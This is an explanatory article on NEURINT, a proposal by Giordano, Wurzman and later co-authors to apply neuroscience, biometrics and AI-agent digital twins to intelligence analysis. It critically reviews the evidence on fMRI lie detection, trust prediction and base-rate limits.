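# NEURINT: James Giordano and Rachel Wurzman's Proposal for Neuroscience in National Intelligence

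## What NEURINT is and the case its authors made for it

NEURINT, short for neural or neurocognitive intelligence, is a proposal for using brain science in national intelligence work. The neuroscientists Rachel Wurzman and James Giordano set it out in a 2014 book chapter. They wanted analysts to interpret what people say and do using research on how brains produce speech, emotion and behaviour. They also wanted analysts to apply that research to themselves, since an analyst's own background affects how he or she interprets other people. Several versions followed, and *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) still presents it as a proposed paradigm.

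Intelligence agencies sort their work by where the information comes from. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, lists six "collection disciplines" in *What is Intelligence?*, and two are relevant to NEURINT. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people. Overt collectors such as debriefers and military attachés gather most of it, although the public associates it with spies. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted signals and includes communications intelligence (COMINT), which comes from messages between people.

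Neuroscientists collect data about the brain and body in several ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the brain's blood. An active region draws in more oxygenated blood over several seconds, so the scan shows roughly where activity rose, but with a delay. The person being scanned must lie still inside a large magnet. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through sensors on the scalp. It follows changes within thousandths of a second but locates them poorly. Biometric signals are features of the body that an instrument can measure from outside, such as heart rate, voice, gaze or facial movement. All these methods record physical signals rather than thoughts. Someone has to infer a mental state from the signals, and the inference can be wrong because a racing heart, for example, can result from fear, anger or climbing stairs.

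### From neuroweapons to NEURINT

Giordano and Wurzman first wrote on the subject in 2011, in "Neurotechnologies as weapons in national intelligence and defense". The paper appeared in *Synesis*, the journal of the Potomac Institute, a Washington-area think tank. Giordano was a vice president of the institute and the journal's editor-in-chief, and Wurzman was a doctoral candidate. They argued that technologies usually thought of as medical could serve as weapons, and were therefore both a threat and an opportunity for the United States. Science News described the paper as a call for the country to be proactive in such research.

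An expanded version appeared as the chapter "'NEURINT' and Neuroweapons" in *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense*, a book edited by Giordano and dated 2015. According to its publisher, CRC Press, Giordano was by then on an ethics advisory panel for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose programmes the chapter repeatedly cites as precedents. Much of the chapter is about drugs and toxins for combat, but a few pages in the middle introduce NEURINT. It counts as a neuroweapon only because Giordano and Wurzman use a broad dictionary definition of a weapon, "a means of contending against an other", which covers anything that gives an analyst an edge over an adversary.

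### Too much data, too little understanding

Wurzman and Giordano start from the problem that cheap communications technology produces far more material than people can read. Analysts rely on software to sort it before they can assess what an adversary is able and willing to do, but the people who design that software build in their own assumptions about what matters. Information about attitudes and intentions, which analysts most want, remains hard to collect.

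The other half of the problem is that outsiders misread culture and motive, which more data would not fix. Political forecasts are unreliable partly because events depend on the separate decisions of many individuals. Giordano and Wurzman argue that military planners have treated psychological warfare as a contest of ideas and ideologies, and have paid too little attention to symbols, emotion, how groups behave under stress and what holds an organisation together. Campaigns based on that view can fail and even produce the opposite of the intended effect. The underlying difficulty is that cultural norms are often opaque, so analysts struggle to recognise their influence on behaviour.

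Wurzman and Giordano hoped that combining better models of group behaviour, more computing power and brain imaging of key or representative individuals might improve forecasts of political change, though they conceded that existing tools detected intentions poorly. They also reported a consensus at a series of Pentagon-sponsored conferences that agencies needed better ways to analyse such human factors, and they proposed NEURINT to meet that need.

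### "What" someone is and "who" someone is

Giordano and Wurzman argue that ordinary biometrics identifies *what* a person is: the same body as before, or a member of some category. A fingerprint database can establish that a man at the border applied for asylum in another country last year, but not why he left home. NEURINT seeks *who* the person is, meaning a particular life as the person lives and recounts it. They use the philosophical terms *idem* (sameness) and *ipse* (selfhood) for the two, and describe the change of approach as a move from reading the body to listening to it.

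Two people's voices may tremble in the same way, one at the memory of a dead brother and the other at the thought of being caught. Software that labels both tremors "fear" discards the difference that an analyst needs. NEURINT would keep a record of each tremor together with the event the person was describing when it occurred and what that event means in the person's life.

This approach depends heavily on prior research. Wurzman and Giordano assume that the relation between bodily signals and brain activity differs from one person to another, so an analyst cannot look up the meaning of a tremor in a table. Researchers must first measure brain activity and outward signs together and work out which neural processes accompany which experiences. Only then can they offer the outward sign as evidence about the experience. Wurzman and Giordano require this for any indicator that an agency uses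 to draw conclusions about what people in a target population feel or believe.

### DCAPS: from sensor to behaviour

The clearest model for that research was a DARPA programme with a medical purpose, Detection and Computational Analysis of Psychological Signals (DCAPS). DARPA wanted to detect early signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression and suicidal thoughts in military personnel. Volunteers agreed to share everyday data: texts, calls, sleeping and eating patterns, online behaviour, facial expressions and posture. Algorithms searched the data for cues of distress, which DARPA planned to compare with markers of distress from neurological sensors, so that a change in someone's speech or routine could stand in for a measurement of the nervous system. The programme was meant to produce a general measure of psychological health, not a diagnosis.

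CRESST, a research centre at UCLA, evaluated two of the resulting tools, VetGuard and SimSensei. VetGuard, a smartphone app from the company Cogito, logged sensor data and audio diaries. SimSensei was a virtual interviewer that inferred mood from facial and other nonverbal data. *DARPA Program Aims to Help Counselors Spot Signs of Stress, PTSD*, from the military communications association AFCEA, describes the interviewer, an on-screen figure named Ellie, and a baseball cap that took EEG readings. In one 12-week exercise, Cogito gathered 51 million data points from phones and gave participants clinical interviews at the start and again later.

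Inferences of this kind have had some success. Place, Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues (2017), a team that included Cogito staff, reported one such success in *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms*. According to the review *Digital health data-driven approaches to understand human behavior*, the indicators that have predicted symptoms of depression and PTSD are simple: the number of outgoing calls, how many different people someone texts, and how fast and how variably someone speaks. A systematic review, *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, cites a study in which heart-rate variability, skin conductance and skin temperature, measured by wearable devices, correlated with clinical ratings of the severity of schizophrenia.

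Wurzman and Giordano proposed a large extension of such methods, from distress to motives, beliefs, values and intentions. Distress is a broad condition that may last for weeks, and clinicians can check the algorithm's result by interviewing a consenting patient. A belief is more specific, and an intelligence service will seldom have an independent way to check whether it inferred the right one. DCAPS makes it credible that everyday behaviour can indicate a general state of mind, which is the first stage of NEURINT, but it does not test the later stages.

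### The analyst as part of the measurement

Up to this point, NEURINT resembles a more careful kind of biometrics. Its more original element is to study the analyst as well. Analysts too grew up with norms and stories that affect which behaviour looks threatening to them and how they interpret it, so the motive an analyst attributes to a stranger partly reflects the analyst's own background as well as the stranger's. To make the analyst's influence visible, Wurzman and Giordano suggest inferring how the analyst thinks, from bodily signals or perhaps word choice, and systematically comparing these inferences with those about the subject.

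Interpretation then proceeds in a loop. The analyst forms a reading, asks how much of it came from their own assumptions, and revises it, never treating any version as final. The authors acknowledge that this looks like a defect in a method meant to guide action, but they reply that the people under study are changing too, so a method that keeps its conclusions open suits its subject better than one that fixes them. The reply has some force, but a commander eventually has to decide, and the chapter offers no rule for when the analyst should stop revising and report.

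Later research on Ellie's interviews gives a concrete example of the worry about the questioner. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) compared models that detect depression from interview transcripts, some using only Ellie's prompts and others only the participants' answers. The prompts helped the models distinguish depressed participants from the others. The models that used prompts focused on a few passages late in the interview, which contained more personal questions about mental health, while those that used answers drew on evidence from the whole conversation. Interviewers often adapt their questions to the symptoms they suspect, so the questions reveal their suspicions. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) extends the finding to three sets of interviews and different types of model.

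A model that seems to assess the patient may therefore be relying on the interviewer's words, and an intelligence analyst working from an interrogation transcript could make the same mistake. These studies support Wurzman and Giordano's account of the problem more than their solution. The 2026 paper recommends evaluating the participant's words separately from the interviewer's, which is simpler than monitoring the questioner's physiology.

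### A layer of context

Giordano and Wurzman state that NEURINT's products have no independent predictive validity, which means that a NEURINT reading by itself is no basis for forecasting what a person will do. This is because NEURINT is essentially reinterpreted HUMINT and SIGINT material, and the reading depends on who reinterprets it. It adds context by suggesting which brain systems and processes were probably at work when the person spoke or acted.

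They thought that context could help interviewers recognise telling bodily signs, or notice when someone invokes a sacred narrative, a story bound up with deeply held values. It could also help officials suit a message to the way its audience thinks. They expected it to improve rapport, and so produce better HUMINT. The most similar existing effort they could name was TRUST, a programme at the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, on judging whom to trust.

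Wurzman and Giordano call NEURINT a distinct form of intelligence because, they argue, it can't be reduced to either brain data or anyone's subjective impression. The label doesn't fit ODNI's usage well, because ODNI distinguishes disciplines by where their information comes from, and NEURINT mostly takes its information from existing disciplines. The chapter describes NEURINT as both a collection discipline and an analysis tool, but the second description is much better supported.

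NEURINT's reliance on existing material solves a practical difficulty. Analysts cannot put a militia leader in a brain scanner, and laboratory results may not hold in a tense interview, a problem psychologists call low ecological validity. Giordano and Wurzman answer that the sophisticated equipment belongs to the research stage. In the field, a collector might need only narratives from electronic sources and observations of behaviour, interpreted using the earlier laboratory work, much as a doctor interprets a symptom without repeating the studies that explained it. Their premise that brain and body are linked differently in different people limits this comparison. If it is right, laboratory findings can give an analyst a range of possible meanings for a stranger's behaviour, but seldom a single one.

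Even a range may improve on current practice. Interviewers already judge hesitation and tone of voice, with or without a theory, and they rarely write down why a source seemed shifty. Under NEURINT, they would state the judgement, compare it with research and consider how they themselves influenced it. NEURINT would be worth having if it did better than unexamined intuition.

An invented case illustrates the difference. A debriefer asks a shopkeeper for the names of the guests at a dinner at his cousin's house. The shopkeeper, who has been talking easily, stops. His voice rises, he looks at the door, and he starts to describe his father's funeral. An ordinary analyst notes that he became evasive when asked for names, infers that he is protecting a militia member, and marks the account as unreliable.

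An analyst using NEURINT first reviews how the shopkeeper sounded earlier, on harmless subjects and on painful ones. Let us suppose that laboratory work with people of similar background has linked this combination of pauses and rising pitch to neural signs of social threat, which shame can produce as readily as guilt. The story he chose to tell, about a neighbour who disgraced the family at the funeral by speaking about its guests to outsiders, now looks relevant. The analyst then examines the debriefer, who was the first to say "militia", asked for the names more sharply than anything else, and had caught two hesitant sources lying that month. In the report, the analyst keeps both explanations open and recommends asking again in a way that does not require the shopkeeper to betray a guest. The analyst also recommends checking the cousin's phone records for that evening, which may settle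 whether the shopkeeper lied.

Wurzman and Giordano acknowledged in 2014 that specific methods for doing this "have yet to be developed". Giordano, Casebeer and colleagues said almost the same about three years later in *Development and Employment of Neurocognitive Science in Intelligence Operations*.

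## Can brain data reveal deception or intent?

Wurzman and Giordano claimed little about lying in their 2014 chapter. In one sentence, they suggested that studying the patterns in a person's stories could help analysts detect deception, including "self-denial", which they thought biometric signals reveal much less well. They gave no experiment or example to support this.

Giordano and Wurzman give more space to the limits of these methods. They thought existing tools detected intentions less well than the thoughts and emotions that accompany them. They accepted that neuroimaging gives fairly reliable information about mental processes in the laboratory, but they doubted that the results would hold outside it and expected neuroimaging to be of limited use for states as subtle as real-world deception. Scanning is also obtrusive, so researchers would have to work out how the test affects the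 person taking it. Genetic data are also poor predictors of particular actions, because genes influence those actions too indirectly.

A brain-based method would not have to be very accurate to improve on existing practice, though. According to *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*, people who judge whether someone is lying are right about 54% of the time, an average over nearly 24,500 judgements. Guessing would get about half of them right. Researchers have also examined 158 possible cues to deception. Liars differ slightly from honest people in vocal pitch and in the length of their answers, but these cues vary so much between people, and even within one honest person, that they are almost useless in practice. The shopkeeper's rising voice, in the example above, is therefore poor evidence that he lied, even for an analyst who knows how he sounded earlier.

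### What a deception scan measures

The polygraph records signs of bodily arousal, such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. An honest person who fears a false accusation can show the same signs as a liar. In the early 2000s researchers turned to fMRI, hoping to observe the mental work of lying instead.

In one of the earliest experiments, researchers gave each volunteer two playing cards and told them to admit having one and deny having the other. The volunteer then lay in the scanner and responded as a series of cards appeared. The researchers looked for brain regions where the blood-oxygen signal was higher during the lie than during truthful answers. Another team came closer to simulating a crime by having volunteers "steal" either a ring or a watch, hide it in a locker and then deny taking either, so that one denial was a lie and the other was true.

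Results from different laboratories agree reasonably well. In 2014, researchers pooled 28 comparisons from 23 studies and found that several brain regions were active during lies more often than chance would explain, although none appeared in all or nearly all of the studies. *Nine Areas of Neuroethical Importance* (Frankel, Cabrera and colleagues, 2017), a submission from a task force of the International Neuroethics Society, lists these regions, which include parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and of the parietal cortex, further back.

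The same regions are active when people concentrate, remember or restrain themselves. A liar usually has to keep two versions of events in mind and suppress the true one, so lying tends to take more effort than telling the truth. But an honest witness trying to recall a date from six years ago also makes an effort, and a well-rehearsed lie may take very little. At least one experiment found that truthful answers were as demanding as deceptive ones, or more so.

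Memory causes a similar difficulty. In one experiment, three people each chose a number and later saw a series of numbers in the scanner. Their own number produced more prefrontal and parietal activity than the others, both when they lied about it and when they only looked at the screen without answering. Another team had volunteers memorise a banknote and a playing card, then showed them these items among others and asked only for a button press each time. The memorised items activated some of the areas that earlier studies had linked to lying, although nobody had lied. Much of the activity attributed to deception may therefore have come from recognition.

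Supporters of the technique accept part of this criticism. Daniel Langleben, who ran some of the first fMRI studies of lying, was asked to argue for fMRI lie detection in a published debate. Langleben (2008) acknowledged that the available studies distinguished lies from truth, or from some other comparison state, but did not positively identify deception. An experimenter can compare true and false answers from the same person, but an interrogator with a single answer cannot.

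The volunteers also may not have been lying at all. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a 2016 brief from the MacArthur Foundation's research network on law and neuroscience, points out that they were following instructions about when to say something false. Nobody was deceived and little was at stake. In *Lying Outside the Laboratory*, Phelps discusses how emotion and mental imagery make it harder to apply laboratory findings to real cases. A suspect may have gone over the story many times, and may be anxious whether or not it is true. Researchers can learn little about how that anxiety affects a scan by testing volunteers in a card game.

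### From a group average to one suspect

Most fMRI deception studies report averages over a group, but an intelligence service needs to know whether a particular person is being deceptive. Studies that report accuracy for individuals often put it at 90% or more. *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, a 2017 article that Giordano co-wrote, notes that researchers obtained such figures under controlled conditions from willing and reasonably relaxed subjects.

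Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010), in *Lying in the Scanner*, tested whether deception can still be detected when subjects resist. They detected it in individuals with 100% accuracy when volunteers cooperated, but with only 33% accuracy when the same volunteers covertly resisted. The main experiment had only 12 participants, so neither figure is precise, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance. The people who most interest an intelligence service have strong reasons to resist, and some will have had training.

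*Polygraphy vs fMRI in Lie Detection* (2016) later compared the two methods by having experts in each try to identify a number that volunteers had concealed. The fMRI experts were 24% more likely to succeed than the polygraph experts. That is a real advantage over the one biological method that agencies actually use, but the earlier experiment suggests that a concealed number can stand out just because the volunteer recognizes it. Detecting recognition could still be useful, for example if a man denies having seen a particular safe house, but the interrogator would already need to know what the house looks like, and the man would have to lie still in a scanner.

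The American intelligence community had expert advice on this question before NEURINT was proposed. The Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned the National Research Council's *Emerging Cognitive Neuroscience and Related Technologies* (2008), which Wurzman and Giordano cite throughout their chapter. The committee agreed unanimously that there was too little high-quality research to support using any single neurophysiological technology, including fMRI, to detect deception. Its members disagreed about the near future. Those who did neuroimaging research largely found the published studies promising, while others were less hopeful. The committee recommended research that combined several kinds of measurement and warned against repeating the biases of earlier polygraph research. NEURINT follows the recommendation to combine measurements by using bodily signals, brain research and narrative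 together.

Courts have been stricter. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude fMRI evidence. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health-care fraud, had gone to the company Cephos for scans that would show he had not meant to cheat the government. One scan indicated that he was truthful and another that he was deceptive. The company's chief executive attributed the second result to fatigue and scanned him again, and this time he passed. The executive conceded in court that the method could not establish whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau was truthful overall. The judges noted that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. They also objected that the defence had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution. By June 2017, according to Frankel and colleagues, no request to admit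 fMRI lie detection had succeeded.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, refers readers to research on the reproducibility of brain imaging. This includes a 2022 paper by Scott Marek and colleagues, who concluded that reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of participants. Such association studies look for brain differences that go with differences in traits such as ability or temperament. Studies that compare a person's lies with the same person's truthful answers can need fewer participants. But NEURINT's research stage would need both kinds of study, because Wurzman and Giordano want to draw conclusions about what members of a whole population feel or believe, and a small group of volunteers from one town can't support such conclusions.

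### Predicting whether someone will keep a promise

Intent is harder to study than deception. A researcher can check whether a volunteer lied about a card by looking at the card, but an intention concerns something that has not happened yet. The person may still be undecided or may later change their mind.

Imaging researchers have mostly studied mental states at the moment of a decision. Frankel and colleagues cite one such study, in which Iris Vilares and colleagues looked for brain activity that distinguishes acting knowingly from acting recklessly, a distinction that matters in criminal law. Volunteers in a scanner decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Some knew it contained contraband, and others knew only that it might. Patterns of brain activity helped to separate the two states, but the researchers recorded them as the volunteers made the choice, while an intelligence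 analyst wants to know about choices people haven't made yet.

IARPA's TRUST programme sought proposals in 2010. According to IARPA's *TRUST*, it aimed to use a person's own signals to assess whether someone else could be trusted. The premise was that people react to signs of trustworthiness without being aware of it, and that sensors might detect the reaction. Wurzman and Giordano understandably felt close to this programme, since it treats the observer as a measuring instrument, much as NEURINT treats the analyst.

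InnoCentive's *INSTINCT*, the announcement of a public contest to analyse the TRUST data, describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers made specific promises to each other. They could gain or lose depending on whether they trusted each other and kept their word. Researchers recorded their neural, psychological and physiological signals. Volunteers either kept or broke their promises, so there was a definite outcome to predict, which most research on intent lacks.

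Contestants had to predict from one volunteer's signals whether the partner would keep a promise. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, divided the data into three parts. Contestants built their algorithms on 40% of the data, for which they had the outcomes, and could test their predictions repeatedly on another 25%. The laboratory held back the remaining 35% for a final test. Of 39 entries, seven or eight (IARPA has given both figures) passed the second stage, and only one still performed well in the final test. According to the government's summary, *INSTINCT challenge*, most of the others had over-fitted, adapting to accidental features of the data they were tested on.

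IARPA (2014) announced that the winner was JEDI MIND, by Troy Lau and Scott Kuzdeba of the defence company BAE Systems. The full announcement, reposted as Boston University's *GPN Student-Scott Kuzdeba, Wins IARPA Award!*, reports an improvement of about 15% over IARPA's baseline analysis. It does not say 15% of what, and the figure is easy to misread as 15 more correct predictions in every hundred.

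The scoring rules give some idea of the size. The contest used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how far apart an algorithm places two groups, in this case the people who kept their promises and those who broke them. It is calculated as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the algorithm cannot tell the groups apart. To win a prize, an entry needed at least 0.7, a threshold that the laboratory set using its baseline. For an algorithm that makes both kinds of error equally often, 0.7 means classifying about 64% of each group correctly. If JEDI MIND's gain was 15% of that score, its d′ was about 0.8, which corresponds to about 66%.

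One team found a weak signal that held up on new data, which no other team in the contest managed. This modestly supports the idea that an observer's body registers something the observer has not noticed. It gives weaker support to NEURINT's focus on the brain, because Lau and Kuzdeba found heart rate and reaction time among the most useful signals. The volunteers were also interacting with the partners they were judging, whereas a NEURINT analyst will often be reading a transcript weeks later. Nobody in the contest tested whether a reader's pulse contains any information about the honesty of a stranger whose words they are reading.

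### Why rare deceivers are hard to find

The contest's organisers used d′ instead of simple accuracy because most volunteers kept their promises. An algorithm that always predicted "will keep it" would have had high accuracy without identifying any promise-breakers. Intelligence services face the same problem on a larger scale because spies and attackers are rare in almost any population they might screen.

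Suppose that 10 people among 10,000 are deceivers, and that an agency has a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of deceivers) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of honest people). This is far better than anything in the TRUST contest. The test flags 9 of the 10 deceivers. It also flags 10% of the 9,990 honest people, which is 999. The chance that a flagged person is a deceiver is

9 ÷ (9 + 999) ≈ 0.9%.

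More than 99 in every 100 people flagged are honest, and the agency has missed one deceiver as well.

Giordano and his co-authors can fairly reply that they never proposed using NEURINT in this way. Giordano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such tools should not be treated as "stand-alone measures" and work best alongside other information. The 2014 chapter likewise offered NEURINT only as added context. Frankel and colleagues note that a lower standard of validity might be enough if an agency wants only to gather information and not to convict anyone, though they also ask how low is too low.

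The arithmetic partly supports the reply. A positive result multiplies the odds that someone is lying by the ratio of the test's hit rate to its false-alarm rate, so the result's value depends on what the agency knew beforehand. The table compares screening a large population with questioning someone already suspected on other evidence. It assumes that each method's false-alarm rate equals its miss rate.

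| Method | Multiplies the odds by | Chance a flagged person is lying, if 1 in 1,000 lies | The same, if 1 in 4 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer who is right 54% of the time | 1.2 | 0.1% | 28% |
| Algorithm with a d′ of 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 39% |
| Test with 90% sensitivity and specificity | 9 | 0.9% | 75% |

For a suspect who already has a one in four chance of lying, even the weaker algorithm would give an analyst some useful information, and the strong test would give a great deal. Context can therefore make a fallible test useful, provided that other evidence has already narrowed the field substantially. The appeal to context is less convincing for another hope in the 2017 paper, that researchers might define brain and cognitive patterns that are "representative – if not predictive" of aggression and violence. Violence is rare too, so using such patterns to pick individuals out of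 a population would produce results like those in the middle column.

Even for a known suspect, the reply depends on a measured error rate and on evidence independent of what the analyst already has, and NEURINT doesn't yet have either. Without an error rate, an analyst cannot know whether a NEURINT reading should multiply the odds by nine, multiply them by 1.2 or leave them unchanged, and may well give the reading too much weight because it mentions a brain region. The analyst can multiply the odds this way only if the reading adds new evidence, and NEURINT mostly reinterprets interviews and intercepts that the analyst has already taken into account. The cousin's phone records would be separate evidence, but if a debriefer distrusts the shopkeeper because he paused, and an analyst then reports that the pause is consistent with neural signs of threat, the agency has counted the same pause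 twice.

NEURINT could more plausibly help analysts discount cues that interviewers overrate. If research showed that shame and guilt produce the shopkeeper's pause equally often, the pause should not change the analyst's estimate of the odds of guilt.

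## How NEURINT moved from brain data to AI models of adversaries

In 2014, Wurzman and Giordano mainly wanted to help analysts understand what people had already said and done. Over the next twelve years, Giordano and a changing group of co-authors increasingly emphasized forecasting what people will do and influencing them. They also came to rely less on recording brain activity.

### Forecasts, campaigns and a test bed

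Giordano and Wurzman took the first step in 2016 in a short article for the Potomac Institute, *Integrative Computational and Neurocognitive Science and Technology for Intelligence Operations*, which proposed a system of three linked modules. Software first collects and summarises news, social media, communications and records of who interacts with whom. The results go to analysts and to forecasting models, which estimate how individuals and groups will feel and behave. Planners use the forecasts to design a campaign to influence a target. Before launching it, they test and refine it using a "cognitive test bed", where researchers measure the neural and bodily responses of people chosen to represent the target.

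Advertisers already do something similar. In the Pentagon collection *White Paper on Bio-Psycho-Social Applications to Cognitive Engagement*, Tovo, Linera and colleagues (2016) present measurements of viewers' attention to advertisements for Adidas, Budweiser and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They also show the company laboratory that does such work with EEG, skin sensors, eye tracking and coding of facial expressions. But a test bed is useful only if the volunteers resemble the target. A brewer can easily recruit beer drinkers, while an intelligence agency would struggle to find volunteers who resemble an extremist group's inner circle.

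The article also proposes a workstation that would record an analyst's EEG while he or she read raw intelligence and wrote reports. Software would use the recordings to adjust its models for the analyst's "cognitive filters". Neurofeedback, in which people see a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it, would improve the analyst's performance. Giordano and Wurzman cite laboratory precedents, including a 2008 study that used physiological measures to judge whether people examining images had detected what they were looking for. That task is much narrower than the one they set in 2014. EEG might show that an analyst's attention had lapsed, but it is hard to see how it could detect a misunderstanding of a foreign code of honour.

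The forecasting module is in tension with the 2014 chapter, which denied that NEURINT readings could predict anything by themselves. By 2016 Giordano and Wurzman thought neurophysiological data could help predict a target's state of mind and resulting behaviour. They wrote that academic work had established a relationship between narratives, neural signals and changes in behaviour, but they cite several laboratories' websites and a Pentagon report that Giordano edited, rather than a particular result that a reader could check.

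### Narratives for "maximal effect"

Influence became the main theme in the 2017 paper by Giordano, William Casebeer, Diane DiEuliis, Jason Spitaletta, Nicholas Wright and Wurzman, which used the Islamic State group (ISIS) as its main example. The six authors proposed using NEURINT to develop narratives with "maximal effect" on the thinking of target individuals and groups, to influence the messages those groups send, and to manipulate psychological states to gain an advantage in operations with or without force. They thought it would be particularly valuable in military information support operations, which the Pentagon used to call psychological operations.

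They cite as a precedent Narrative Networks, a DARPA programme meant to use a better understanding of how brains process stories to guide political and military dealings with extremist groups. They describe this programme and IARPA's TRUST programme as "NEURINT-like", and say that assessment and influence both need more research.

Giordano's own contribution to the 2016 Pentagon collection better shows what such a narrative might be like. He notes that terrorist groups often recruit adolescents, whose stage of neurological and psychological development makes them vulnerable. Tovo and colleagues print his advice for counter-messages, which is to appeal to emotion instead of logic, avoid stressing the dangers of joining, undermine the group's promise of belonging, and offer another route to social acceptance. The advice is sensible and based partly on brain research, but an experienced youth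 worker might well have given it too.

The six authors submitted their paper to a study that ODNI had commissioned to help plan ten years of social and behavioural research for intelligence analysis. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) lists it in an appendix as one of 62 papers received in the second call for contributions, in May and June 2017. The listing does not mean the committee endorsed NEURINT. The National Academies did, however, name neuroscience in general among the very different fields that researchers would have to combine to exploit most of the opportunities in the survey.

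### AI agents and digital twins

Giordano and Elise Annett published the latest version in July 2026, without Wurzman. Annett is a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington, where Giordano now heads a centre on deterrence and weapons of mass destruction. They want to use NEURINT for deterrence "left of bang", a military phrase for acting before an attack.

Suppose an agency wants to know how a general who commands his country's missiles would respond to new sanctions. The system would start with data such as intelligence reports, foreign-language news, economic figures and metadata showing who contacted whom. The thirteen types of data that Giordano and Annett list do not include direct recordings of brain activity. Two of the types, "behavioral analytics" and "commercial sensing", might include biometric signals, but Giordano and Annett do not define either term.

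Several AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, would then analyse the data. One would analyse political speech, another would model the psychology of leaders, and others would track cultural narratives and the mood on social media. Another would contribute neuroscience research on stress, threat perception and biases in decision-making. Other agents would compare all this with historical precedents and incoming intelligence.

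Supervisory software would combine the agents' work into one assessment and keep revising it. Giordano and Annett do not explain how the software should weigh conflicting findings from different agents. Matching findings could also mislead, because agents built on the same language model are likely to share its errors.

The assessment would feed into a cognitive digital twin, a computer model that estimates how a person, organisation or population is likely to respond and is updated as new data arrive. For the general, it might give a 60% chance that he disperses his missiles, 30% that he waits and 10% that he seeks talks. The agency could then use the model to estimate how those chances would change under milder sanctions. A human analyst would interpret and check the results, and Giordano and Annett insist that the process should never become fully automated.

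Giordano and Annett want to intervene as well as forecast. While conventional action before an attack might disrupt an adversary's supplies or money, they want to prevent hostile intent from forming, divide hostile organisations and make weapons programmes look less worthwhile to the people running them. They hope to find points where a small intervention would have a large effect. For biological weapons, agents would study scientific publications, patents, funding and conference attendance to work out why a group is pursuing a particular capability.

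This design uses neuroscience mainly as background research for one of the agents. Neuroscience also remains in the second half of Giordano and Annett's definition of NEURINT, which covers neuroscience techniques that help intelligence staff pick out important signals from noise. The 2016 test bed used volunteers, but this design uses simulations to estimate how a target would react.

To put the design into practice, Giordano and Annett recommend an interagency centre of excellence and secure AI systems that can combine classified and open data while recording each item's source. They also recommend building validated digital twins of leadership teams, organisations and adversary networks, using NEURINT in planning for areas ranging from biodefence to influence campaigns, and setting up a governance framework.

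### A new discipline or a new name?

If no one records the target's brain, NEURINT may be hard to distinguish from the behavioural analysis that intelligence agencies already do. Giordano's account of the difference has changed. In 2016 he and Wurzman called NEURINT a "new kind of intelligence collection modality". Ten years later he and Annett call it an "integrative layer" that would combine existing sources and complement the traditional disciplines. The newer description fits better because NEURINT relies on existing material.

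Anything distinctive about NEURINT therefore has to come from neuroscience. In their Potomac Institute article, Giordano and Wurzman argue that analysts often treat people as rational actors, whereas neuroscience increasingly shows that emotion and social identity also drive decisions. The conclusion is sound, but the two papers they cite for it appeared in *Political Psychology* and the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, and psychologists had reached it largely by studying behaviour. An agency could test whether brain research adds anything by running the 2026 system with and without its neuroscience agent and comparing the forecasts. Giordano and Annett do not report such a comparison or give a case in which neuroscience changed an assessment.

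The wider literature on cognitive warfare, a loosely defined term for conflict aimed at how people think, has the same weakness. In *Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare* (2026), Nilsson, Haga and Hellström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency reviewed 52 texts and found that 44 were purely conceptual and only three were primarily empirical. Several texts mention neuroweapons or neurotechnology without giving examples of how they would be used, and often without defining them. The researchers also point out that writers in the 1940s already described psychological warfare as the application of psychology to war.

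The review does not discuss NEURINT by name, and Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge that other literatures cover neuroweapons more thoroughly, so their findings count against NEURINT only indirectly. They also argue that a military concept can be useful without being precise, for instance by drawing attention to a problem and winning money for research. NEURINT's supporters could use this argument, since the term may well have done some of both for the problem of analysts' own biases. But no one can test whether the method works until the term has a definite meaning.

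In August 2026, *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace* (Giordano and Schmidle, 2026) proposed "population neuroanalytics", the use of AI to find patterns linking brain mechanisms, psychology and collective behaviour. It also proposed "synthetic cognitive modeling", which closely resembles the digital twins in Giordano's July article with Annett. Giordano and Schmidle state that such models do not replicate actual brains and that perfect prediction is unrealistic, but argue that even imperfect prediction can give a significant strategic advantage.

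### How ready is it?

The statements about readiness did not grow steadily stronger. In 2016 Giordano and Wurzman wrote that the techniques were "ready to move from the laboratory". In 2017 the six authors said that specific methods were "yet to be fully developed". In 2026 Giordano and Annett wrote that the original idea "can now be operationalized".

The first two statements are less contradictory than they look. The rest of the 2016 sentence is a request to test the techniques outside the laboratory, in practical settings. The 2026 statement is stronger, and it doesn't fit well with the same article's recommendation to build validated digital twins. If validated twins have yet to be built, an agency can assemble the system now but cannot yet know whether its forecasts are reliable.

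Seven months earlier, a group that included one of the 2017 authors had published a much slower timetable in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025), which placed NEURINT among the issues most relevant in ten years or more. William Casebeer, one of its co-authors, also wrote the 2015 paper that Giordano and Wurzman cite for their three-module system and for the claim that the system's unfinished parts would not take long to mature.

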